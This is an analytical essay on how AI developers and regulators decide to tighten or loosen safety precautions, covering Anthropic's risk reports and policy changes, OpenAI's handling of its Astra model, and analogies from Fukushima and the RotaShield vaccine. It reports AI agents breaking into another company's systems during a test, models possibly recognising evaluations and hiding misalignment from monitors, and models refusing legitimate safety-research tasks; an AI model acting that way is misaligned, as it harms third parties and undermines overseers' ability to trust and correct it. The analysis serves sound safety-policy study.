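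This second route to the threshold doesn't depend on a proxy test, so it can't be exhausted as a set of questions can. But progress is noisy, and Anthropic compares it with a trend over at least three generations of models. A developer that waited until the doubling was clear would learn only afterwards that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic partly addresses this by counting expected doublings as well as observed ones, though an expectation is again a matter of judgement.

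### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next full assessment in August. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Model 2 in the headline was an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos 5. The assessment covered three threats, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's guide, notes that Anthropic argued more formally about misalignment than about automated research or chemical and biological weapons.

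The first of the eight claims in that argument is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which roughly means being able to do serious harm without anyone noticing. The other claims mostly concern how likely the models are to have harmful tendencies and whether Anthropic's safeguards would contain them. If a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that the company didn't know about, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm would be prevented. The argument therefore depended heavily on the claims that such misalignment was absent and that the models weren't capable enough to act on it effectively.

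Anthropic called unknown misalignment of this kind "very unlikely", based on four narrower claims. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each suggested that it was "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of how these models were trained each suggested that it was "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is more confident than any of the four claims, which is justified only if they provide reasonably independent evidence.

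Suppose that everything except the alignment assessment puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 10%. If the assessment would catch 80% of such cases and never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces the chance to about 2%. If it would catch only 30% because the models recognise the tests, the chance after a clean result is still about 7%. In its list of limitations, Anthropic acknowledged that models might be aware of tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than it believed.

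In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

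Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight because they had worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Two groups can agree that the risk is low but disagree about what would keep it low. If METR is right, the rating will become less reliable as models improve, even if the safeguards keep working. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this. A case against misalignment may at first rely heavily on what models can't do, but as the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need evidence about monitoring, internal restrictions and the model's tendencies, which are the parts of the argument METR trusted least.

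Evidence on automated research was moving in the same direction. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than before, because they had begun to reach the ceiling of its task-based tests. Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into the company's products and systems. Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Even doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily have met the threshold, since progress also depends on things like computing power.

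METR examined this section of the report too, with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer can be right that its models aren't yet causing a catastrophic risk and still be late to notice that they need closer attention.

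Readers can't fully check that conclusion. METR published it alongside its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing the evidence could itself increase the risk. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to give its own overall conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to trust its interpretation of the redacted evidence. METR reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

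### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. As at Anthropic, the people who weigh unclear evidence work for the company or sit on its board.

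OpenAI has also applied safeguards before proving that a model needs them. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could significantly help a novice cause severe biological harm.

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced that the company was pausing internal work with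 Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. The company also began to monitor every use in which the model could act as an agent, including during training and testing.

These precautions raised computing costs and delayed research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. In mid-August, many research tasks and the largest planned training run were still on hold. Some of the delay had a separate cause, though. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to secure its research systems.

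The company also adopted a rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue an activity. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Continuing by mistake could let a model break into another company, which is worse than wasting some computing time on an unnecessary pause.

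By 1 September, OpenAI was no longer uncertain whether Astra met the Critical threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model did. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

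OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. It concluded that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and prepared to release the model, with limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. This finding would also relax precautions, but it needed different evidence. On one set of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still didn't refuse about one in twelve, so OpenAI's argument depended on filters, monitoring and restrictions on users to stop what the model let through. Once a developer can no longer argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it has to justify its confidence in each safeguard that keeps people from using that ability.

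### Google DeepMind's early warnings

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* combines "critical capability levels" with early-warning tests, each with an alert threshold that a model should reach before the level itself. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one of the cybersecurity levels. Google DeepMind judged that the model was still below the level and responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

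An alert lets a developer respond to unclear evidence without treating the danger as established. It is useful only if the gap between the alert and the danger is longer than the developer needs to prepare, and Anthropic's trouble with its sixfold buffer suggests that nobody can measure that gap well. After a model reaches a critical level, Google's own governance bodies decide whether the safety case is adequate before general release. The 2025 version of Google's framework extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

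### Too much confidence, or too little?

Some critics think tests can't provide the assurance these policies require. In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk of human extinction from AI, argue that testers can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because a better prompt might have succeeded where theirs failed. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely on tests as their main way of ensuring safety, and that a policy built around thresholds implies more confidence than is justified.

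The objection rules out certainty, but developers can make a reasonable decision without it. For example, they can reasonably conclude that a model that can't write a working ten-line program won't take over a power grid. Evidence for an upper bound can also come from outside the test, such as the months of public use that METR considered in its May review of Opus 4.6. The objection is much stronger for a new model that does well on the proxies, has never been in public use and may recognise the tests.

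*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026) argues, from a safety engineering perspective, that work on AI safety cases misuses the method it borrowed. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start listing hazards while they are still designing the system, change the design to remove or control each one, and explain in the safety case why those controls work. A developer making an inability argument has no such control to cite. Nobody designed the model to be bad at hacking, so the developer can say only that testers looked for the ability and didn't find it. The next round of training may also remove the limit without anyone intending it. Engineers can at least test a filter against its known purpose.

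The opposite objection is that developers can't prove that a model lacks a capability, so requiring them to rule out a danger will lead to safeguards based on weak evidence. Anthropic's account of biology gives this some support, since Anthropic says the tests its models pass aren't enough to argue strongly that the risk is high. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Users face these interruptions whether or not the model would have helped an attacker.

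None of these policies literally requires developers to prove a negative, and weak evidence of danger can justify a precaution if its burden is small compared with the harm it might prevent. The complaint about proving a negative is stronger once capable models routinely pass a proxy test. A developer that relies on that test then can't rule out the danger for any new model, so it learns nothing about the particular model it is testing.

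Developers can sometimes resolve unclear evidence with a harder test. In cybersecurity, OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from being unable to rule out the Critical threshold to finding that Astra met it, because experts could give the model real software and see whether it broke in. Biological capabilities are slower and more dangerous to test, as Anthropic found with its laboratory trial. A precaution adopted because the evidence is unclear may therefore last a few weeks in cybersecurity and indefinitely in biology, even if the two dangers are equally likely.

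## What must AI developers do before loosening a safeguard or a commitment?

A developer may adopt a precaution because the evidence is unclear, or promise one for future models, and later decide that it is too burdensome. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the company's own leaders and board can then weaken the precaution, mostly by the same procedure they would use to strengthen it. The best-documented case is Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

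### What Anthropic dropped

In the previous version, from May 2025, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. Version 3.0 doesn't contain that commitment.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists several other changes. Anthropic no longer promises to secure its most capable future models against theft by hostile states regardless of what its rivals do. It now recommends that level of security for the whole industry. It also dropped its promise that, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, it would explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy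 without explanation.

Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, so the rewrite did not reduce protection for any existing model. But the purpose of promising a precaution in advance is to bind the company later, when the promise has become harder to keep.

The old promise had an escape clause that, in 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would still have started with strong safeguards and could have weakened them only after pointing to such a rival. It now starts with weaker safeguards and promises to add stronger ones only if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead.

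Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor close to having one can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. The promise shifts the burden of proof, because unclear evidence about rivals would once have left the precaution in place but now leaves Anthropic free to continue. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

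### The reasons and the evidence

Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was that a careful developer that pauses alone may fall behind careless ones and lose its ability to do safety research. Another was that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very burdensome safeguards or a pause. The second reason is a good argument against making a precaution too burdensome to trigger, because the people who judge the evidence will then want it to be reassuring.

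Anthropic supported its first reason with a forecast. It writes that the situation it fears, in which its own pause lets careless developers set the pace, "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. That may be right, but the 2024 clause would have required a rival that had crossed a threshold or was about to, and Anthropic changed the policy without showing that such a rival existed.

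Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The process is the same whether a change removes a promise to pause or adds a new safeguard, and it doesn't require any outsider to agree.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that a company suffers consequences for breaking its promises even if they weren't hard commitments and it had a strong reason to break them. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic, though their first reaction was rather negative. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was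 small. They also welcome the new risk reports. But they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy it without becoming more open in return.

The escape clause weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but doesn't fully answer it. Williams and Freund point out that many people took the commitment to pause as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Their argument for honesty is a good reason to withdraw a promise the company wouldn't keep, but it doesn't show that the risks are acceptable without that promise.

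Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The recommendation of "very high evidentiary standards" for analyses of threats from AI therefore now applies, though it isn't binding. Anthropic must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model above the threshold. That duty may not apply yet, because the company had said on 9 November that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't crossed the threshold.

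On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no incident had forced the decision. Anthropic can evidently pause without having promised to, and it can also decide for itself when to resume. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

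### Smaller changes

Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, treats some loosening differently from tightening. When a risk report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep it or track and report noteworthy changes. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that changes don't significantly increase the risk, unless they are temporary. The public may not learn of a change until the next report, three to six months later.

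Each new report also describes the safeguards in place when it is written, so small changes can add up, as they can at a nuclear plant. If Anthropic considered a 5% increase in risk insignificant and allowed one in each report, the risk would rise by almost half over eight reports.

If a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that rivals' models make its own contribution to the risk relatively small, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. The report otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

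The policy also requires a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company couldn't meet it. This is a sensible rule, but a company can nearly always give another reason for lowering a goal. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed part of a security project from 15 May to 30 September, saying that the same staff would do more good on a different security goal (Anthropic, 2026). That may well have been true, but only someone with inside knowledge could check it.

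In October, for example, Anthropic relaxed a precaution on the basis of an AI-assisted finding. It had set a goal of regularly checking a representative sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave, to find any serious conflicts that Claude could detect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later run on another sample also flagged nothing. Anthropic retired the whole goal on 19 October, 18 days after its target date, and acknowledged that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended.

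Suppose the existing reviews miss ten serious conflicts in the sample. A check that independently catches half of such conflicts would miss all ten only about one time in a thousand, but a check that misses the same kinds of conflict as the existing reviews would find none of them. Anthropic could learn which kind of check it had by running a positive control, a test on planted conflicts that the existing reviews are known to miss, but it doesn't mention one in its notice or give the size of either sample. Stopping the check may still have been reasonable, since the other reviews continue and Anthropic can restart it at any time.

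On the same day, Anthropic reported much better evidence about an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. In February it had set the standard that the system must match or beat the people in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. The system attempted the same eight questions as they had, against three generations of filters, winning 23 of the 24 comparisons and tying the other. If Anthropic ever wanted to rely less on the bounty programme, it would at least have a direct comparison against a standard it had set in advance.

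Looser rules can also improve testing. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It said the short deadline led to rushed elicitation, which can make a dangerous model look safe.

How a company announces a change also affects whether anyone examines it. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that the promise added needless complexity, but its web page summarising the new version listed the additions and didn't mention the dropped promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the change in May, when Claude Opus 4 came out.

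### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI has stricter written conditions for one kind of loosening. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to show that it is doing so. By contrast, it starts work on stronger safeguards when a model merely seems likely to cross a threshold.

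The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), but the reasoning behind it can be sound. If four out of five attackers would switch to the rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's filter prevents only a fifth of the harm it otherwise would. In the earlier arithmetic, the minimum chance of danger that justifies keeping the filter then rises fivefold, for example from 0.1% to 0.5%. But the claim that most attackers would switch is itself a finding that relaxes precautions, so it needs evidence.

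Two developers with this clause couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other indefinitely, because only the one with stronger safeguards may loosen them, and they must remain stronger than the other's. A single careless developer could still lead everyone else to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether that condition is met. They can act without the Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse their decision.

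OpenAI doesn't have to meet the competitor clause's conditions when it rewrites the framework itself, even if it removes those conditions. It follows its usual procedure whether a change tightens or loosens the framework. In the same April update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks, explaining that persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm.

The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI can therefore end a halt by writing its own standard. In 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework, and two weeks later it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

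### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This duty is the same whether the change loosens or tightens the framework, and the state doesn't have to find the justification convincing. A developer that quietly ignores its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which also gives developers a reason to promise less.

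New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish and justify material changes but sets no higher bar for changes that loosen safeguards or commitments. The bill that the legislature first passed would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

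The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must record how and why they changed their framework and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days, whether the change strengthens or weakens it. The office doesn't have to approve changes first. But the framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art", and a developer is much more likely to breach that requirement by weakening the framework than by strengthening it.

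The Code sets a higher bar for finding that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, such as one that has already been through the full assessment. This finding lets signatories skip the evaluation by independent outsiders that they normally need. To use this exemption for a particular risk, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. This last condition becomes weak once models reach the top of a benchmark. If both score 100%, the new model meets this condition even if it is far more capable, and the developer has to catch the difference when judging the other conditions.

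These laws may also not cover changes to developers' best-known policies. Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for SB 53 and the EU Code in May 2026. A developer could weaken its voluntary policy while leaving the legal document unchanged, and might have no legal duty to justify the change. Anthropic did publish its reasons for version 3.0, so critics could examine them.

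## What if a precaution creates risks of its own?

A rule that treats loosening precautions differently from tightening them works only if people can tell the two apart. This is easy when a precaution affects only one risk. But some precautions lower one risk and raise another, so the same finding can be a reason to remove one protection and strengthen a different one.

### Where the risk goes

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener give a general analysis of these risk-risk tradeoffs in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. The target risk is the one a precaution aims to reduce, and a countervailing risk is one it increases. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the book, explains that they distinguish four types of tradeoff, based on whether the countervailing risk is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The table applies these types to a town that closes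 its bathing lake because of bacteria.

| | Same people | Different people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset: the swimmers go to another lake and catch the same infection there | Risk transfer: the crowd dirties the next town's lake, and its regular swimmers fall ill |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution: the swimmers go to a fast river, and some drown | Risk transformation: the extra traffic to the next town kills a pedestrian |

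Early car airbags transferred some risk from adults to children. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, according to US figures from 1997 cited in Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag could do better on both counts, and Wiener calls such options "risk-superior".

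Regulators often overlook countervailing risks, partly because each has a narrow remit and partly because the people who bear the new risk may have no say. But people also exaggerate these risks. In *Redistributing Risk* (1985), Whipple wrote that nobody knew how often safety measures shifted risk, and that many, if not most, worked without conspicuous shifts. Wiener likewise thinks it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation did more good than harm. A developer that claims its filter causes harm therefore needs evidence, just as it would if it claimed the filter was unnecessary.

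### Japan after Fukushima

Within 14 months of the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan had stopped producing nuclear power. Nuclear plants had supplied over 30% of its electricity, and power companies mostly replaced this with imported fossil fuels, which cost more. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimates how many people died because of the higher prices.

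Households in each region could buy electricity from only one company, which needed the government's permission to raise its prices. Prices therefore rose in jumps, at different times and by different amounts in each region. By the end of 2014 they had risen by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had relied on nuclear power for 28% of its electricity, but by only 15% in the Chugoku region around Hiroshima, which had relied on it for 3%. Using monthly data from 21 large cities, Neidell and colleagues found that households used less electricity starting a month or two after each rise, especially in winter. Most heating in Japan runs on electricity, and very cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more.

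Neidell and colleagues estimate a toll of at least 1,280 deaths in these cities between 2011 and 2014. The cities have 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure would be over 4,500 if people elsewhere responded in the same way. They compare this with a projection that radiation from the accident will eventually kill 130 people.

That comparison is slightly off, because closing the other reactors could only prevent new accidents, not undo the one that had already happened. At 130 deaths per accident, the closures would have had to prevent about 35 accidents in four years to save as many people as the cold killed. If the next accident would have killed 10,000 people, the chance of it happening in those years would have had to be about 45%. The figure of 130 also leaves out deaths from the evacuation and the loss of people's homes. Still, the closures probably caused more deaths than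 they prevented in those years, unless the remaining reactors were far more dangerous than the accident suggested.

Whether this estimate is a relaxing or a tightening finding depends on what someone proposes to do about it. Suppose officials had seen it in 2012. It would have been a relaxing finding if someone used it to argue for restarting the reactors because closing them was killing people in winter, and a tightening finding if someone used it to argue that households needed more protection from the cold. The government could have subsidised heating and kept every reactor closed. But if officials had held the estimate back for extra review because it favoured a restart, people could have gone through another winter without that help.

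### The first rotavirus vaccine

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants, and in the late 1990s it killed about 600,000 young children a year, nearly all of them in poor countries. The US approved the first vaccine against it, RotaShield, in August 1998, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In July 1999, the CDC recommended postponing vaccination until at least November. Its *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* explains that 15 vaccinated infants had reportedly developed intussusception, a blockage that occurs when the bowel folds in on itself. The maker suspended distribution that July, and in October the CDC's advisory committee voted to stop recommending the vaccine.

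According to MIT Technology Review, the CDC first estimated that the rotavirus vaccine caused a blockage in one child in 2,500, but about a year later the best estimate was one in 10,000. Rotavirus killed only 20 to 40 people a year in the US, so withdrawing the vaccine there was at least arguable, although the virus also put many children in hospital.

In poor countries the balance was very different. Suppose rotavirus kills one child in 200, or 50 in every 10,000. Even if the vaccine prevented only half of these deaths and every blockage was fatal, for every 10,000 children vaccinated it would save 25 and kill one, or four by the earlier estimate. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* concludes that the US decisions had "foreseen but unintended consequences" for use of the vaccine abroad. A health minister would have struggled to defend giving children a vaccine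 that the US had rejected for its own. It is uncertain how many children died as a result, since many poor countries might have been unable to buy or deliver the vaccine anyway.

The reports of blocked bowels were both a tightening and a relaxing finding. They led officials to act against a danger, but they did so by giving a reason to remove a precaution against rotavirus, the vaccine itself. A rule that reserves close review for relaxing findings would have applied it to the claim "children can do without this vaccine." The claim "this vaccine harms infants" would have received only ordinary review, although the first estimate of that harm was about four times too high. For American infants, withdrawing the vaccine substituted one illness for another. For children abroad, the result was closer to a risk transformation, and nobody on a US committee had the job of representing them.

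### Hackers, defenders and safety researchers

Limits on AI models with strong hacking skills can also both reduce and create risk, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software can help attackers exploit them and defenders fix them. Suppose a developer discovers that most of the people its cybersecurity filter blocks are defenders. The developer could present this as a relaxing finding, that the filter is stricter than necessary, or as a tightening finding, that the filter is leaving dangerous flaws unfixed.

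Which risk matters more depends partly on whether defenders or attackers can act faster. Wider access probably makes people safer if defenders would fix a flaw within a week of finding it and attackers would need a month to exploit it, but it may make them less safe if hospitals take a year to install the fix. A developer can reduce both risks by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. However, volunteers who maintain free software may find the vetting harder to pass than a large company would.

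Filters can also hinder people who study AI safety. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes an informal experiment with four models from 2025 or earlier. The task was to rewrite harmful queries as safe ones of the same length and technical level, using the same 100 items in three runs. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave degraded or partial answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task. The experiment illustrates the problem, but it is too small and too old to show how often current models do this.

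A finding that the filter blocks harmless research supports relaxing a precaution. But outside safety research is also a precaution, so if the filter is weakening that research, the finding also supports strengthening one. The developer can't solve this by trusting anyone who mentions safety research, because an attacker can do the same. It could check who the researchers are, but then it would be choosing who may study its models.

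### The dispute over cryptography research

In December 2026, people disagreed about whether AI companies should pause research that was uncovering a danger. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Both had planned to take several years to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers, but now planned to finish in the first half of 2027.

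Officials had already described the discoveries in two ways. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), stated on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the NSA issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. A threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread, so both statements may be true. But a reader who saw only one of them could easily misjudge how urgent the problem was.

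*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Among other things, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people should trust a cryptographic system because it has withstood rigorous attack, not because nobody has attacked it. She also argues that a pause wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, since nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI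 companies. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

Her claim that a pause wouldn't stop adversaries can also be labeled either relaxing, because it is a reason not to adopt a precaution (the pause), or tightening, because it is a reason to keep looking for weaknesses so that defenders learn about them first.

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence that others could too, though both are leading American developers and less advanced rivals might need much longer. Her argument is strongest for the new standards, because people will soon depend on them and it is much better to find a flaw before they switch than after. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, similarly said in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, unless it breaks all of them.

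The argument is weaker for the old cryptography. Defenders already know they should replace it, so finding another weakness mainly helps them decide what to replace first and how quickly. A thief could use the same weakness until everyone has stopped using the old systems. A pause that covered only research into new attacks on those systems would therefore avoid much of the danger and keep much of the benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken a step in this direction by adding safeguards to stop their models helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, though they haven't announced a pause in their own research.

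### Choosing a label

A simple rule is to label a finding by the worst risk that would rise if people acted on it. If loosening a filter would make a biological attack more likely and save some students a little time, a finding that supports loosening it counts as relaxing, and nobody needs to estimate a probability to see that. But the rule goes wrong when the worst risk is very unlikely. A nuclear accident near Tokyo could be worse than a cold winter, so a finding that favoured restarting the reactors would always count as relaxing, however many people the cold was killing.

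The rule also gives an advantage to whoever can think of the worst catastrophe. A developer that wants to loosen a filter could say that it hinders safety researchers who might otherwise discover that a model is about to escape human control. If keeping the filter raises the worst risk, a finding that supports loosening it no longer counts as relaxing a precaution, and so avoids the extra scrutiny. Sunstein makes a similar objection to the strong precautionary principle, that every option carries some possible risk.

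Labelling by total expected harm avoids this because it weights each risk by its probability. A finding is relaxing if the action it supports would raise the total. Suppose a developer estimates that a cybersecurity filter prevents 10 units of harm by stopping attackers and causes 6 by hindering defenders. Removing the filter would raise total harm by 4 units. A new study then finds that the filter causes 15 units of harm. If the developer uses the new figure, removing the filter would lower total harm by 5 units, so the study isn't a relaxing finding and doesn't get close review. The developer would have to decide whether to believe the study before deciding how carefully to check it.

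The developer could use the old estimates instead, but then nearly every finding that challenges a sensible policy would count as relaxing. Suppose that, on the old estimates, a second filter would prevent 1 unit of harm and cause 3. A study showing that it would prevent 8 is a reason to add the filter, but the study would count as relaxing because the old estimates imply that adding the filter would raise total harm. The rule would therefore give extra scrutiny to findings that support a change in either direction, and so favour whatever the developer already does.

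Whoever calculates the total can also influence it by deciding whom to count. For RotaShield, counting only American children could support withdrawing the vaccine, while counting all children could support keeping it. Even if the total is calculated honestly, it may not show that one group benefits while another is harmed.

The remaining option is to drop the label and give the closest review to findings that would do the most harm if people acted on them and they were wrong. For a filter against biological weapons, this usually gives the same result as the original proposal, since wrongly removing the filter is much worse than wrongly keeping it. But the finding about RotaShield's side effect would also have received close review, even though it looked like an ordinary alarm. This option fits the reasoning behind the C/H threshold better than the other two, because the threshold depends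 on how bad each mistake would be, not on which action is called a precaution.

Its main weakness is delay, because people remain exposed to the danger while a serious alarm waits for a long review. CDC's first response to the reports about RotaShield suggests a way to reduce that risk. It recommended a postponement and left the longer-term decision until October. Rotavirus in the US spread mostly in winter and spring, so a short pause in summer did little harm. A pause in the AI companies' cryptography research could be much more harmful if rivals kept working.

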